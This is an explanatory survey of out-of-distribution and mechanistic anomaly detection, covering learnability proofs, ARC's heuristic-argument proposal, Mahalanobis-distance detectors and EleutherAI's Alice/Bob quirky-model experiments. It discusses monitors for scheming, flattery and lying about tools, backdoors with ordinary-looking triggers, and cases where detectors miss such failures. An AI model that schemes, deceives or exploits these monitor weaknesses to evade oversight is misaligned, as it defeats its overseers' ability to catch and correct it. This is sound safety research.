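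Detection can be unlearnable even when the distributions of familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. Fang and colleagues showed this under mild conditions on the available rules. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) strengthened the result in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They showed that no algorithm works for all non-overlapping pairs of distributions, even with no restriction on the rules and even if the necessary sample size may differ from pair to pair. Any finite sample is compatible with infinitely many such pairs, because unfamiliar inputs could lie in the gaps between the familiar samples.

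Further assumptions make detection possible. If the two distributions are always more than some known distance τ apart, the detector can flag every input further than τ from its nearest training example. It then never misses an unfamiliar input, and its false alarm rate approaches zero as the training examples fill the familiar region. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that such a gap is sufficient, and that a single sample size works for every pair of distributions if the familiar regions are also limited in extent. Detection is also possible when the distributions are closer together, as long as they do not overlap and one of them has a sufficiently smooth density.

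Fang and colleagues also give an exact condition for the common case where developers have only a few familiar datasets. For bounded inputs, detection is learnable if and only if, for each familiar distribution, a single rule comes close to the lowest possible rates of both errors against every unfamiliar distribution that might accompany it. They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. Their longer paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), proves similar impossibility results for AUROC, so the need to choose a threshold is not the only source of difficulty.

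The positive results require a guarantee about the unfamiliar distribution, such as a minimum distance from the familiar one, but do not require anyone to name it. Familiar data cannot provide this guarantee.

### Features learned for another purpose

Classifier-based scores can also miss an unusual input when the classifier didn't need to learn the features that set it apart. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and then showed it dogs. Its training hadn't required it to tell dogs from cats, so its features for the two overlapped almost completely, and a distance-based detector had an AUROC of 0.54.

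To see how much of the error comes from the features, Li and colleagues trained a separate classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage no real detector has. With features from a very large model trained on internet-scale data, its AUROC on a difficult set of unfamiliar images was still below 0.95. Actual detectors did much worse, largely because they had no way to select the useful features. Computing distance along only the most useful feature directions raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others, so choosing them requires knowing what to detect, as does choosing a test statistic.

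Confidence is a poor test of whether an input is unusual because it measures how sure a classifier is about which label is right. A classifier can be unsure about a familiar photograph that shows two objects, and very confident in a wrong label for an unfamiliar one. Across 14 image classifiers, scores based on logits failed to flag more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average.

Li and colleagues also tested the obvious fix of adding a class for "anything else". They trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It put bottles and cans in that class, but not hamsters or mice, which look more like porcupines. Supplying such examples means starting a list of alternatives, and the detector works only for things similar to those on the list.

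Not every miss in these experiments would matter in practice. Li and colleagues report that a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another left more than 95% of examples from a different dataset for the same task unflagged. If the model also answers those examples correctly, flagging them would be unhelpful. Li and colleagues note that developers often want a model to handle unfamiliar data, and that training it to be unsure about such data can make it less accurate.

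### Recent results on images and text

The difficulty of detection depends mostly on how much the foreign data differ from the familiar data. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports a detector built on CLIP, a model that links images with text. With CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, as the familiar data, the detector's AUROC was 0.9997 for handwritten digits but 0.84 for CIFAR-10, which contains similar photographs of other things. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) presents a harder test drawn from ImageNet's validation set. None of its 21 detectors had a miss rate below 64.4% with any of the eight classifiers. The classifier that did best on other datasets had a miss rate that averaged 21% on those datasets but was 65% on this one.

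For text, the usual likelihood score is perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts each successive fragment, or token:

perplexity = exp( −(1/*n*) Σᵢ log *p*(token *i* | earlier tokens) )

*AP-OOD* (2026) compares detection scores for a small language model on five kinds of unfamiliar text. Perplexity had a mean AUROC of 0.78 and nearest neighbours 0.65. On posts from the forum 4chan, nearest neighbours had an AUROC of only 0.39, meaning it usually rated them as more normal than the familiar text. The paper's own method, which learns how to combine the activations for separate tokens, reached a mean of 0.87 but still missed 56% of unfamiliar texts on average. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes comparing a text's likelihood under a fine-tuned model with its likelihood under the original pretrained model, which is used in place of the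 missing numerator in Bayes' theorem.

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, tested whether such detectors help to catch misbehaviour that nobody anticipated. They trained a guard model, which classifies conversations as safe or unsafe, after removing seven kinds of failure from its training data, including flattery, scheming and lying about using software tools. They then set thresholds that flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations. The guard model alone caught 39% of failures, averaged across the seven kinds. Adding perplexity and the Mahalanobis distance between activations raised this to 46%.

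The combined monitor raised detection of scheming from 37% to 51%, but it caught less than 1% of the cases in which a model lied about missing or failed tools. Feng and colleagues explain that perplexity averages over the whole conversation, so a few odd words in a long ordinary exchange barely change it. Adding up many measurements loses power in the same way when most of them are normal.

### Unusual inputs and unusual mechanisms

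All these experiments test whether a detector can separate familiar data from unfamiliar data. A developer worried about a changed mechanism instead needs to know whether the model is handling an input in its usual way or in a new one. Either can happen with both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The vault model from the first section, which predicts whether the cameras will show a diamond, gives an example of each of the four combinations.

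| | Usual mechanism | Unusual mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary input** | On a normal day, the model predicts a diamond because nobody has opened the vault. | After retraining, the model receives the records of a normal day and predicts a diamond because a certain guard signed the log. |
| **Strange input** | The guards begin to write their log in Swahili. The model still predicts a diamond because nobody has opened the vault. | On the night of the theft, the camera settings are unlike any before. The model predicts a diamond because of the photograph in front of the lens. |

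The prediction is correct in all four cases. An input detector flags both cases in the bottom row and neither in the top row, so it gives a false alarm on the Swahili log and misses the change in the retrained model. It flags the theft, but it would also have flagged those camera settings if the diamond had still been there.

Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili to measure false alarms. The guard model alone flagged none of them, but adding the distance between activations made it flag 98.4%. Adding 20 of the translations to the detector's baseline cut this to 7.6% without reducing the average detection of misbehaviour. This correction is easy to make, provided that someone has checked that the new inputs are harmless.

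There is less evidence about the opposite error. In three of the seven test sets, Feng and colleagues paired ordinary prompts with abnormal replies, and adding both detectors raised the share caught in each. But the detectors read the replies as well as the prompts, so the misbehaviour was in the text they read, whereas the retrained vault model gives the same reply as before.

A score that depends only on the input, such as the likelihood under a separate generative model, is certain to miss the change. The records of a normal day get exactly the same scores before and after retraining, so the AUROC for telling the two versions apart on those records is 0.5, however good the generative model is. Confidence and energy are computed from the vault model's logits, so they can change only if the logits do. Nearest-neighbour distance could reveal a new mechanism that leaves the logits unchanged,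 if the mechanism alters the features in the layer where the detector measures them.

An input detector can still help when unusual mechanisms tend to occur on unusual inputs. A backdoor triggered by an odd word in the guards' log is easy to detect this way, but whoever plants the backdoor can choose a less conspicuous trigger, such as several common words in a particular order.

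## Detecting unusual reasons: the original proposal for mechanistic anomaly detection

A backdoor's trigger can look ordinary, but the model has to process it in an unusual way for the backdoor to work. In 2022, Paul Christiano and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies the theory of AI alignment, proposed looking for the unusual processing itself. Christiano described the idea in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to reveal information it contains about a situation that people cannot check for themselves. The vault model, for instance, may contain information about the photograph even though its predicted footage shows only a diamond.

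In mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD), a reason for a model's behaviour is unusual if it is not among the reasons that explain the model's behaviour on trusted data. Most of the work in the proposal is defining what counts as a reason.

### The formal problem

Let *f* be a function that combines the model with one property of its output, so that *f*(*x*) is a single number for each input *x*. For the vault, it could be how strongly the model predicts that the footage will show a diamond. Let *D* be the trusted data, E[*f*] the average of *f* over *D*, and *x*\* a new input. On *D*, the value of *f* varies around its average for certain reasons. The question is how much of the deviation

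*f*(*x*\*) − E[*f*]

those same reasons account for, and how much is due to something new.

As a made-up example, suppose *f* is the sum of two numbers that the model computes. One of them, *a*, depends on the door records and averages 6 over *D*. The other, *b*, depends on the camera settings and is 0 throughout *D*, so E[*f*] = 6. Two new inputs both give *f* = 10, a deviation of 4. If *a* = 10 and *b* = 0, the usual variation in *a* accounts for the whole deviation. If *a* = 2 and *b* = 8, then *a* alone would have put *f* 4 below its average, and the output is high only because of *b*. Real networks rarely split into a sum like this, so the proposal needs a more general notion of explanation.

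A simpler plan would be to check whether the model's activations on *x*\* are unusual. In a short talk, *Heuristic Arguments* (2023), Eric Neyman, another ARC researcher, gave two reasons for wanting more than this. First, simple outlier detection treats every direction in activation space as equally important, although some affect the model's behaviour far more than others. Second, the anomaly may lie in a combination of activations, such as the product of three of them.

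Suppose three activations are always 1 or −1, and on trusted inputs their product is always 1. The four possible combinations are (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1), and they are equally common. Each activation then averages 0 and no two are correlated. A new input gives (1, 1, −1), whose product is −1. Each value and each pair of values in it also occurs on trusted inputs, and a detector based on means and covariances gives it the same score as every trusted input. But if the model's output depends on the product, the model is doing something it never did on *D*.

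Neyman described ARC's alternative as finding the features that causally explain why the model does well on *D*, then using only those features to predict how well it does on *x*\*. If the prediction is right, the usual reasons are enough to explain the model's performance. If the model does well but the features do not predict it, the detector flags *x*\*.

### Explanations that presume independence

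There are two ways to explain why the vault model predicts a diamond. What ARC calls the teleological explanation is that training adjusted the model to match reality, and in reality diamonds stay where people leave them. ARC sets this explanation aside because the weights determine what the model does, whatever process produced them. The mechanistic explanation describes how these weights, applied to this distribution of inputs, produce this pattern of predictions.

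A mathematical proof would be the most convincing explanation, but nobody expects to prove that a large network's weights make the diamonds in its predictions stay where they are. ARC wants a weaker kind of explanation called a heuristic argument, which estimates a quantity by presuming that the parts of a calculation are independent. The estimate is revised whenever someone points out a dependence. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano et al., 2022) sets out this programme.

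For example, suppose that on *D* the diamond is on its pedestal on 90% of days, and the owner wears it on the others. The model computes an internal value *s*, which is 1 if it expects the diamond to be on the pedestal and 0 if not. From this it predicts two readings: *c* is 1 if the camera shows a diamond, and *w* is 1 if the pedestal registers the right weight. An investigator who knows only that *c* and *w* each average 0.9 presumes that they are independent, and estimates that both are 1 on 81% of days. Then she notices that the model copies both from *s*. Their covariance must equal the variance of *s*, which is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so she corrects the estimate:

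E[*cw*] = E[*c*] E[*w*] + Cov(*c*, *w*) = 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90

On *D*, the two readings agree because both depend on *s*. On the night of the theft, the thief leaves a photograph for the camera and a lump of glass for the scales. The model again predicts that both readings will be 1, but now *s* is 0, so the explanation that worked on *D* doesn't account for their agreement.

The same bookkeeping works inside a network. Suppose a neuron computes *z* = 3*x* + 4*y* and outputs *z* if it is positive and 0 otherwise, where *x* and *y* are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. If *x* and *y* are independent, *z* has variance 9 + 16 = 25 and standard deviation 5, and the neuron's average output is 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. If someone shows that *x* and *y* are jointly normal with a covariance of 0.5, the calculated variance of *z* rises by 2 × 3 × 4 × 0.5 = 12, and the average output becomes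 about 2.43. These calculations don't require running the network. The means and covariances of one layer give approximate means and covariances for the next, and so on to the output. ARC calls the general method, which can also track relations among three or more values, cumulant propagation.

A perfect forgery is a hard case for any account of normal reasons. Suppose a robber replaces the diamond, between two frames of video, with a replica that is identical down to the position of each atom. ARC argues that the usual explanation still fails. Normally the atoms stay in place because small disturbances are too weak to move them, whereas here a very large disturbance happened to leave the same arrangement behind. ARC thinks it is plausible to say that a robber who kept the diamond on camera for the normal reason has, by definition, not stolen it. This is reasonable for diamonds, but it helps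 only if the model represents the relevant difference, and a model that tracks only pixels has no separate mechanism for a replica.

Heuristic arguments can also contain conditions. Xu explained this to the interviewer Daniel Filan in 2023. Suppose the model makes some internal check that comes out the same way on every trusted input. An argument for why the model behaves well on *D* will then rely on that result. An input on which the check comes out differently breaks the argument, and the detector should flag it without anyone working out what the model will do next. (The same rule might flag a model for reading a new year's date for the first time, and it could fail on a model that was already scheming throughout *D*; both objections concern the choice of baseline.)

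ARC's post names causal scrubbing, developed by Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, as one other candidate for a formal notion of explanation. Researchers using it start with a hypothesis about which parts of a network matter for some behaviour and what information each part carries. They then replace activations with those from other inputs that should be interchangeable if the hypothesis is right, and check whether the behaviour persists. ARC expected causal scrubbing and its own approach to run into similar difficulties.

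### Scoring an input by the least favourable set of reasons

A real model will have many reasons for predicting a diamond, and some may be bad, but we can't tell which from the trusted data. Even if nobody tampered with a camera on any day in *D*, the model could not have ruled it out in advance, so it may have assigned tampering some probability. A complete explanation of its predictions then includes tampering as one way the footage can show a diamond.

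ARC proposed an algorithm for this situation. In the simplest case, the model has *N* separate reasons, and reason *k* accounts for a share *p*ₖ of the behaviour on *D*. The owner cannot say which reasons are bad, but has prepared *D* carefully enough to be sure that the bad ones have a total share below some small number ε. A set *S* of reasons is "plausibly good" if it accounts for at least 1 − ε of the behaviour:

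Σ *p*ₖ over *k* in *S* ≥ (1 − ε)(*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*_N)

For all the owner knows, any such set could be the complete set of good reasons. The algorithm therefore gives the new input the lowest score that any of them allows:

score(*x*\*) = min over plausibly good *S* of the fraction of the behaviour on *x*\* that *S* explains

A low score here means that the input is suspicious, which is the reverse of the usual convention for anomaly scores.

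Suppose the vault model has four reasons for predicting a diamond, and the owner sets ε = 0.01.

| Reason for predicting a diamond | Share on *D* | Score of a new input where this is the only reason | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody opens the vault | 0.900 | 1 | passes |
| A guard inspects the diamond and puts it back | 0.092 | 1 | passes |
| Someone puts a photograph in front of the lens | 0.005 | 0 | flagged |
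| The main camera fails and a spare one films the diamond | 0.003 | 0 | flagged |

A plausibly good set can leave out reasons whose shares total at most 0.01. The inspections have a share of 0.092, so every plausibly good set includes them, along with the undisturbed vault. A set can leave out the photograph, the spare camera or both, because their shares total only 0.008. If a new prediction depends entirely on an inspection, every plausibly good set explains all of it and the score is 1. If it depends entirely on the photograph, the set that contains only the undisturbed vault and the inspections explains none of it, so the score is 0. A prediction that is 70% due to an undisturbed vault and 30% due to a photograph scores 0.7.

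The owner never has to say that photographs are bad, or even know that the model has a reason involving photographs. The algorithm flags both the photograph and the spare camera, because both are rare enough that they could be bad. It therefore raises a false alarm whenever the spare camera is the reason. A thief's trick that played no part in the behaviour on *D* also gets a score of 0, since no set of reasons drawn from the explanation of *D* can account for it. The proposal deals with unconceived alternatives by treating anything outside the well-established reasons as suspicious, so the owner does not need a likelihood for the catch-all hypothesis.

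The owner needs a good value for ε. With ε = 0.004, a plausibly good set can leave out the spare camera but not the photograph, so the algorithm flags the harmless reason and passes the theft. With ε = 0.1, the set can also leave out the inspections, so the owner gets a false alarm on every inspection. ε has to be above the total share of the bad reasons and, ideally, below the share of each common good reason. The owner can't determine this range from the behaviour on *D* and has to rely on knowledge of how the data were collected.

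The algorithm also needs a list of reasons that matches how the model works. If an investigator describes the model too coarsely, they might merge the undisturbed vault and the photograph into one reason, "an image of a diamond reaches the lens". The merged reason has a share of 0.905, so every plausibly good set must include it and the algorithm doesn't flag the theft. If instead a "reason" could be any rule that sorts inputs into good and bad, some rule would always accept nearly all of *D* and reject *x*\*, and the algorithm would flag everything. ARC says that choosing a set should be like picking terms from a sum, not like training a classifier that can cherry-pick cases.

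Even a correct list of reasons can cause false alarms if it is long. ARC's example is a model with a billion equally important reasons for expecting objects to stay where they are, when ε is one in a billion. The algorithm can leave out any one of them, so it flags ordinary inputs. The same thing happens with 200 reasons that each have a share of 0.005 when ε is 0.01. ARC considered these false alarms mild and manageable, either by making ε smaller or by asking the AI for plans whose reasons follow the usual distribution. However, a smaller ε requires cleaner data, because ε still has to exceed the share of the bad reasons.

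Xu gave Filan a more hopeful estimate of the false alarm rate on new inputs from the same distribution as *D*. If a mechanism never appears in a million trusted inputs, its probability is unlikely to be much more than one in a million. A detector that flags every mechanism absent from the trusted inputs should then raise false alarms at roughly that rate. This reasoning is right for a single mechanism, but the probabilities of many rare mechanisms add up. If a model had a million equally common mechanisms, a random sample of a million inputs would miss about 37% of them, and the detector would flag about 37% of new inputs. The estimate therefore depends on the model having few mechanisms compared with the number of trusted inputs, or on the explanation grouping similar mechanisms together. Xu's example of grouping is a model that adds two numbers larger than any it has seen. If the model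 uses the same algorithm as before, the detector should not flag the input.

For a real network, ARC proposed replacing the sum with an explanation π of the behaviour on *D*. A sub-explanation keeps some of the mechanisms in π and ignores others. For example, it might keep the effect of *s* on the camera reading and drop the effect of a photograph. The algorithm would search for the sub-explanation that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the behaviour on *D* and as little as possible of the behaviour on *x*\*. In 2022 ARC was "quite optimistic" about this extension, but the step from shares of a sum to parts of an explanation was still informal.

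### A version without heuristic arguments

In *A gentle introduction to mechanistic anomaly detection* (2024), Erik Jenner, a researcher outside ARC, restates the problem without relying on heuristic arguments. Jenner presents MAD as an easier substitute for building an AI that never does anything too bad. The developer only has to flag outputs while the system is running, rather than removing all bad behaviour in advance. The developer flags outputs produced for unusual reasons, whether or not those reasons are bad. The hope is that every bad output has an unusual reason, even if many unusual reasons turn out to be harmless.

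In Jenner's version, a mechanistic anomaly detection task consists of a function, usually a neural network; a distribution of trusted inputs, on which the function's behaviour is assumed to be normal; and a distribution of untrusted inputs, some normal and some anomalous. Whoever builds the detector has the function and a sample of trusted inputs. They may also have untrusted inputs, but without labels, since labels would make the task ordinary supervised learning.

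Jenner also explains why the detector might work without anyone understanding the network. Suppose a simple vault model first predicts the state of the room, then generates an image from that prediction. The diamond is either safe, stolen with a screen hiding the theft, or stolen with nothing hiding it. The first two states produce the same image. Researchers who study only safe days can trace the path from the records to "safe" to the image, and they also find other parts of the network that never seem to matter. When a thief puts up a screen, that path no longer accounts for the image, because one of those other parts produced it.

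The check would work just as well without the label "safe" on the researchers' diagram, because it only tests whether the parts they traced are enough to produce the output. Researchers need to know which computations matter on trusted data, but not what those computations mean. With causal scrubbing, for example, they could search for a part of the network that is sufficient for its performance on trusted data, and flag inputs on which that part is no longer sufficient. Jenner adds that choosing which parts to search over, and searching efficiently, would be difficult in practice.

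The restatement does not define "anomalous mechanism". *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, a follow-up by Jenner and collaborators, says that there is no generally accepted definition, and that finding one is arguably the biggest part of the problem. It proposes collecting cases in which people agree that the mechanism differs, and testing detectors on those. It also suggests a version of ARC's worst-case search in which the detector looks for any explanation that fits the trusted data but fails on the new input, and flags the input if there is one. The explanation need not be a heuristic argument, but the search still depends on which explanations the researcher allows.

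ARC's original post contains several such test cases, of which backdoors are the cleanest. To make the test hard, ARC suggested that the defender commit to a detection method before an attacker chooses how to insert the backdoor. ARC expected detection to be much easier than finding a backdoor without seeing an input that triggers it, since the defender only has to recognise the attack when it arrives.

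Other cases involve mechanisms that no one planted. A language model might write that a character gives a wrong answer because the model lacks the knowledge to give the right one, or because it predicts that the character would lie. Given many examples of the first kind, a detector should flag an example of the second. ARC also proposed a test in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, in which a small pattern called a glider travels diagonally. Two sensors are 50 cells apart both horizontally and vertically. In every training example where the far sensor registers a live cell exactly 200 steps after the near one, a single glider has passed both. The detector must flag cases where two separate gliders happen to hit the sensors with the same timing. The test is a small version of the vault problem in which researchers can inspect the whole grid.

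### How far ARC has got

The proposal requires a formal definition of an explanation, a way to find explanations for what a model does, and a way to check whether a given output is due to one of them. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) called all three very difficult in *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* ARC had some intuition for why the definition and the check should be possible, and expected significant progress on them within six months. It had no simple argument that finding explanations was feasible, and thought this step was the most likely to fail.

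The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since concentrated on explanations. *Competing with sampling* (2025) reports that ARC reorganised its research around a more concrete goal, predicting a network's outputs better than random sampling can. Sampling means running the network on many random inputs and averaging the results. Someone who understands why a network behaves as it does should be able to estimate that average equally well from the weights, using the same amount of computation. ARC's "matching sampling principle" is the conjecture that such a method exists for every kind of network, at least on average over networks with random weights.

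The reason for avoiding samples is close to the worry about unconceived alternatives. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Mike Winer of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) explains that a mechanistic method must never assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. His example concerns the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. Suppose someone checks 1,000 numbers and their scores add up to −30. A sampler assumes the other numbers are similar, so it divides by 1,000 and estimates −0.03. A mechanistic estimator starts by presuming that the scores are independent and average zero. Under that presumption, the 1,000 known scores give no information about the rest, so the estimate is −30/2³⁰, which is practically zero. The presumption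 could be wrong, but ARC thinks some further argument would then show why.

In May 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published its main result so far in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is one of the simplest kinds of neural network, and the MLPs in this paper have random weights, as they would before training. ARC's method estimates the network's average output over normally distributed inputs by propagating means, covariances and higher-order relations through the layers, without running the network on any input. For a fixed number of layers and sufficiently high accuracy, this is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the number of neurons in a layer.

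In experiments on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions beat sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases they matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic, although they often took longer to run because ARC had not optimised the code for the hardware. They did even better on rare events. Running a network a million times gives only about a 1% chance of seeing an output that occurs once in 100 million inputs. With a similar amount of arithmetic, ARC's method sometimes estimated such probabilities with an error below 30%. The method can therefore estimate how often a behaviour occurs without a single example of it, though someone still has to specify the behaviour.

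*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), the paper behind this result, traces the basic method to 2022 work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano and colleagues introduced it for arithmetic circuits. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes methods ARC has developed that compete with sampling on several problems outside neural networks, including estimating how many solutions a random logical formula has. ARC has also launched a public contest with the company AIcrowd to improve its estimates for random MLPs.

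None of this yet explains a trained model of realistic size. The MLP method starts by treating activations as normally distributed and then tracks the simplest departures from that. ARC notes that in a trained network, particular, more complicated dependences, such as those among three activations in the example above, can matter much more. It suspects that the method could work if it received "advice" about which dependences to track, updated with each step of training. Random networks have no learned mechanisms, so success on them is little evidence of how hard it is to separate one learned mechanism from another.

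ARC has another reason to follow a model through training. As Winer notes, most cryptographers believe that one can scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly learn anything from its code beyond its output for each input. If someone scrambled a network's weights in this way, analysing the finished network would be hopeless. Certain tests for prime numbers may be similarly hard to analyse, even though nobody has scrambled them. ARC hopes to avoid the problem by recording new structure in the weights as training creates it.

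Winer wrote in June 2026 that MAD is an optional part of ARC's plan and is mostly on hold. According to Winer, nobody has turned the idea into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for it. Winer wrote, "I can't even begin to articulate how MAD would work", and had the impression that nobody else at ARC could either, though many colleagues remained optimistic. This is more pessimistic than ARC's view in 2022, when it thought that applying explanations would be easier than finding them. The ε algorithm is precise for a list of separate reasons with known shares, but the missing conjecture would have to specify what replaces that list in a real network.

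Christiano returned to lead ARC later in 2026 and explained why in *Returning to ARC*. He thinks it very likely that every computation, including a large AI model, has a good explanation in principle, but more likely than not that finding the explanation is much harder than training the model. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. If the plan fails, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will know within 6 to 12 months. He still believes that explanations would let developers train a model to produce the cause of a reassuring observation, such as the diamond being in the vault, and not just the observation. But ARC has spent little time on this recently, because he expects finding explanations to be the bottleneck.

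## Detectors that measure distance between activations

While ARC works on a theory of explanation, other researchers have tested detectors that don't need one. The simplest kind records a model's activations on trusted inputs and flags new inputs whose activations are far from those on the trusted inputs.

### Mahalanobis distance

The detector fits a Gaussian, a normal distribution in many dimensions, to the features of the trusted inputs. This means estimating their mean μ and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The anomaly score of a new input with features *x* is its Mahalanobis distance from the mean:

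*d*(*x*) = √[ (*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ) ]

This is like measuring distance in standard deviations, except that the length of a standard deviation depends on the direction.

Suppose two activations each have mean 0 and variance 1 on trusted inputs, with a correlation of 0.8. The formula then becomes

*d*² = (*x*₁² − 1.6 *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₂²) / 0.36

An input with activations (1, 1) has a distance of 1.05, and about 57% of trusted inputs have a larger distance. An input with activations (1, −1) has a distance of 3.16, and only about 0.7% of trusted inputs have a larger one. In both inputs, each activation is one standard deviation from its mean. The detector flags (1, −1) because two activations that normally rise and fall together have moved in opposite directions.

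A version that requires less computation ignores the correlations and divides each activation by its own standard deviation. It gives both inputs a distance of 1.41, so it misses this anomaly. Researchers still use it because a full covariance matrix is hard to estimate. Each layer of Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, produces 4,096 activations per token, so the matrix has more than eight million distinct entries. If there are fewer trusted examples than activations, the matrix has no inverse, and researchers have to adjust the estimate or drop some directions.

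*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the version that takes less compute to the change in activations from one layer to the next. It reports that inputs which cause misbehaviour stand out most in directions that hardly vary on clean inputs. Dividing by the standard deviation gives those directions more weight. Neither version can detect an anomaly that doesn't change means or covariances, such as the change in the product of three activations that ARC's approach is meant to detect.

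### Alice and Bob

Besides planting backdoors, researchers can test such a detector on a model that answers the same question by two different mechanisms. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (Mallen and Belrose, 2023) fine-tunes models to answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and by a faulty rule when it mentions Bob. The first digit of Bob's sums is one too high, so his answer to 3 + 29 is 42. Asked whether a city has more than 30,000 inhabitants, Bob says yes if it is in one of the ten most populous countries. Asked whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, he says yes if it is in the eastern one.

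Mallen and Belrose trained a probe at each layer to judge whether a statement was true, and used the probes' outputs, one number per layer, as the detector's features instead of raw activations. They fitted a Gaussian to these features on easy questions with Alice in the prompt, then tested whether Mahalanobis distance could separate Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions. The step from easy to hard imitates a situation in which people can check a model's answers only on questions they can answer themselves.

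The first version of the paper covered only addition and reported an AUROC above 0.99. A later version introduced twelve datasets and gave detection results for eleven of them, with average AUROCs between 0.90 and 0.95 depending on the type of probe. Scores on most of the arithmetic tasks were close to 1, but those for identifying authors were between 0.72 and 0.88.

In these experiments, every trusted prompt contained the name Alice and every anomalous one contained Bob. EleutherAI, the research group that ran them, later pointed out that a detector could therefore get a perfect score just by picking up the name.

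### More names and a second model

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) made the test harder by using 16 Alice-like names and 16 Bob-like names. The trusted data came from the easiest quarter of the questions and used four of the Alice-like names. The test data came from the hardest quarter and used the last twelve names in each group. None of the test names appeared in the trusted data, so an unfamiliar name no longer indicated an anomaly. With Mistral 7B, the extra names made detection worse, or at least no better, on every dataset except modular addition.

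Johnston and colleagues fine-tuned two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, using all 32 names. Mahalanobis distance on activations averaged an AUROC of 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama, with large differences between tasks. The next table gives the mean AUROC over all the detectors they tried, not just Mahalanobis distance.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.962 | 0.971 |
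| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| Population of a city | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.804 | 0.524 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.736 | 0.529 |
| Whether a review is positive | 0.488 | 0.528 |

Some of the scores are low because there was little to detect. Llama did not learn to treat the two groups of names differently on the test questions about hemispheres and implication. But it did learn Bob's rules for populations and reviews, and the average detector still scored close to chance on both.

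The population questions also had an accidental flaw. In the examples with Alice-like names, the correct answer was always yes for the easy questions and always no for the hard ones, so every normal test case had an answer that never occurred in the trusted data. This flaw makes detection harder, but it can't fully explain Llama's score, because it also affected Mistral.

EleutherAI found the Llama results discouraging and then gave this line of work a lower priority. Llama followed Bob's rules less strongly than Mistral did, but it still clearly followed them on tasks such as these, so a model can acquire an important new behaviour that these detectors do not reliably catch.

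Detection improved when the detector could analyse many test inputs together. Johnston and colleagues gave one detector the unlabelled test inputs as a batch, so that it could find directions in which they varied much more than the trusted inputs. Its average AUROC was 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. Batch analysis suits datasets in which all the anomalies come from one faulty rule. EleutherAI notes that it may not help if there are more kinds of anomaly than examples, since each anomaly could then be of a new kind. It also doesn't suit a developer who has to stop the first bad output, because the detector needs a batch of inputs to analyse.

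### The same answer by a different rule

Bob's rule often gives the right answer. For example, a village in Portugal has fewer than 30,000 inhabitants, and Portugal is not one of the ten most populous countries, so Alice and Bob both answer no. Johnston and colleagues scored these "agree" cases separately. These cases are the closest in the experiments to the vault on the night of the theft, because the output is correct and only the reason for it has changed.

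| Model | All cases | Alice and Bob agree | Alice and Bob disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.816 | 0.828 | 0.790 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.741 | 0.750 | 0.712 |

Mahalanobis distance did slightly better when the answers were the same. Most of the other detectors showed a similar pattern, so they were not just detecting wrong answers. This is good evidence that activations can reveal differences in mechanism that don't show in behaviour.

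However, the prompts still differ, because one contains an Alice-like name and the other a Bob-like name. The groups of names are arbitrary, so a detector can only exploit them if the model has learned to represent them differently. The detector might therefore be responding to the model's recognition of a Bob-like name rather than its use of Bob's rule. If retraining changed the vault model's mechanism on ordinary records, the input would contain no such cue.

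EleutherAI also suggested that a quirky model might compute both answers every time and choose between them at the end. Most of its activations could then be nearly the same in both contexts, even though a different rule determines the answer in each.

### How far apart the two contexts are

One measurement explains much of the variation between tasks. Let μ_A and μ_B be the average activations at some layer for Alice-like and Bob-like prompts, and let Σ be the covariance matrix for both groups combined. The separation between them is

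*S* = ‖μ_A − μ_B‖² / Tr(Σ)

where Tr(Σ) is the sum of the variances of all the activations. Johnston and colleagues found that no Mahalanobis detector did well when *S* was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. The main exception was a set of science questions whose correct answers switched from almost always "true" in the trusted data to almost always "false" in the test data.

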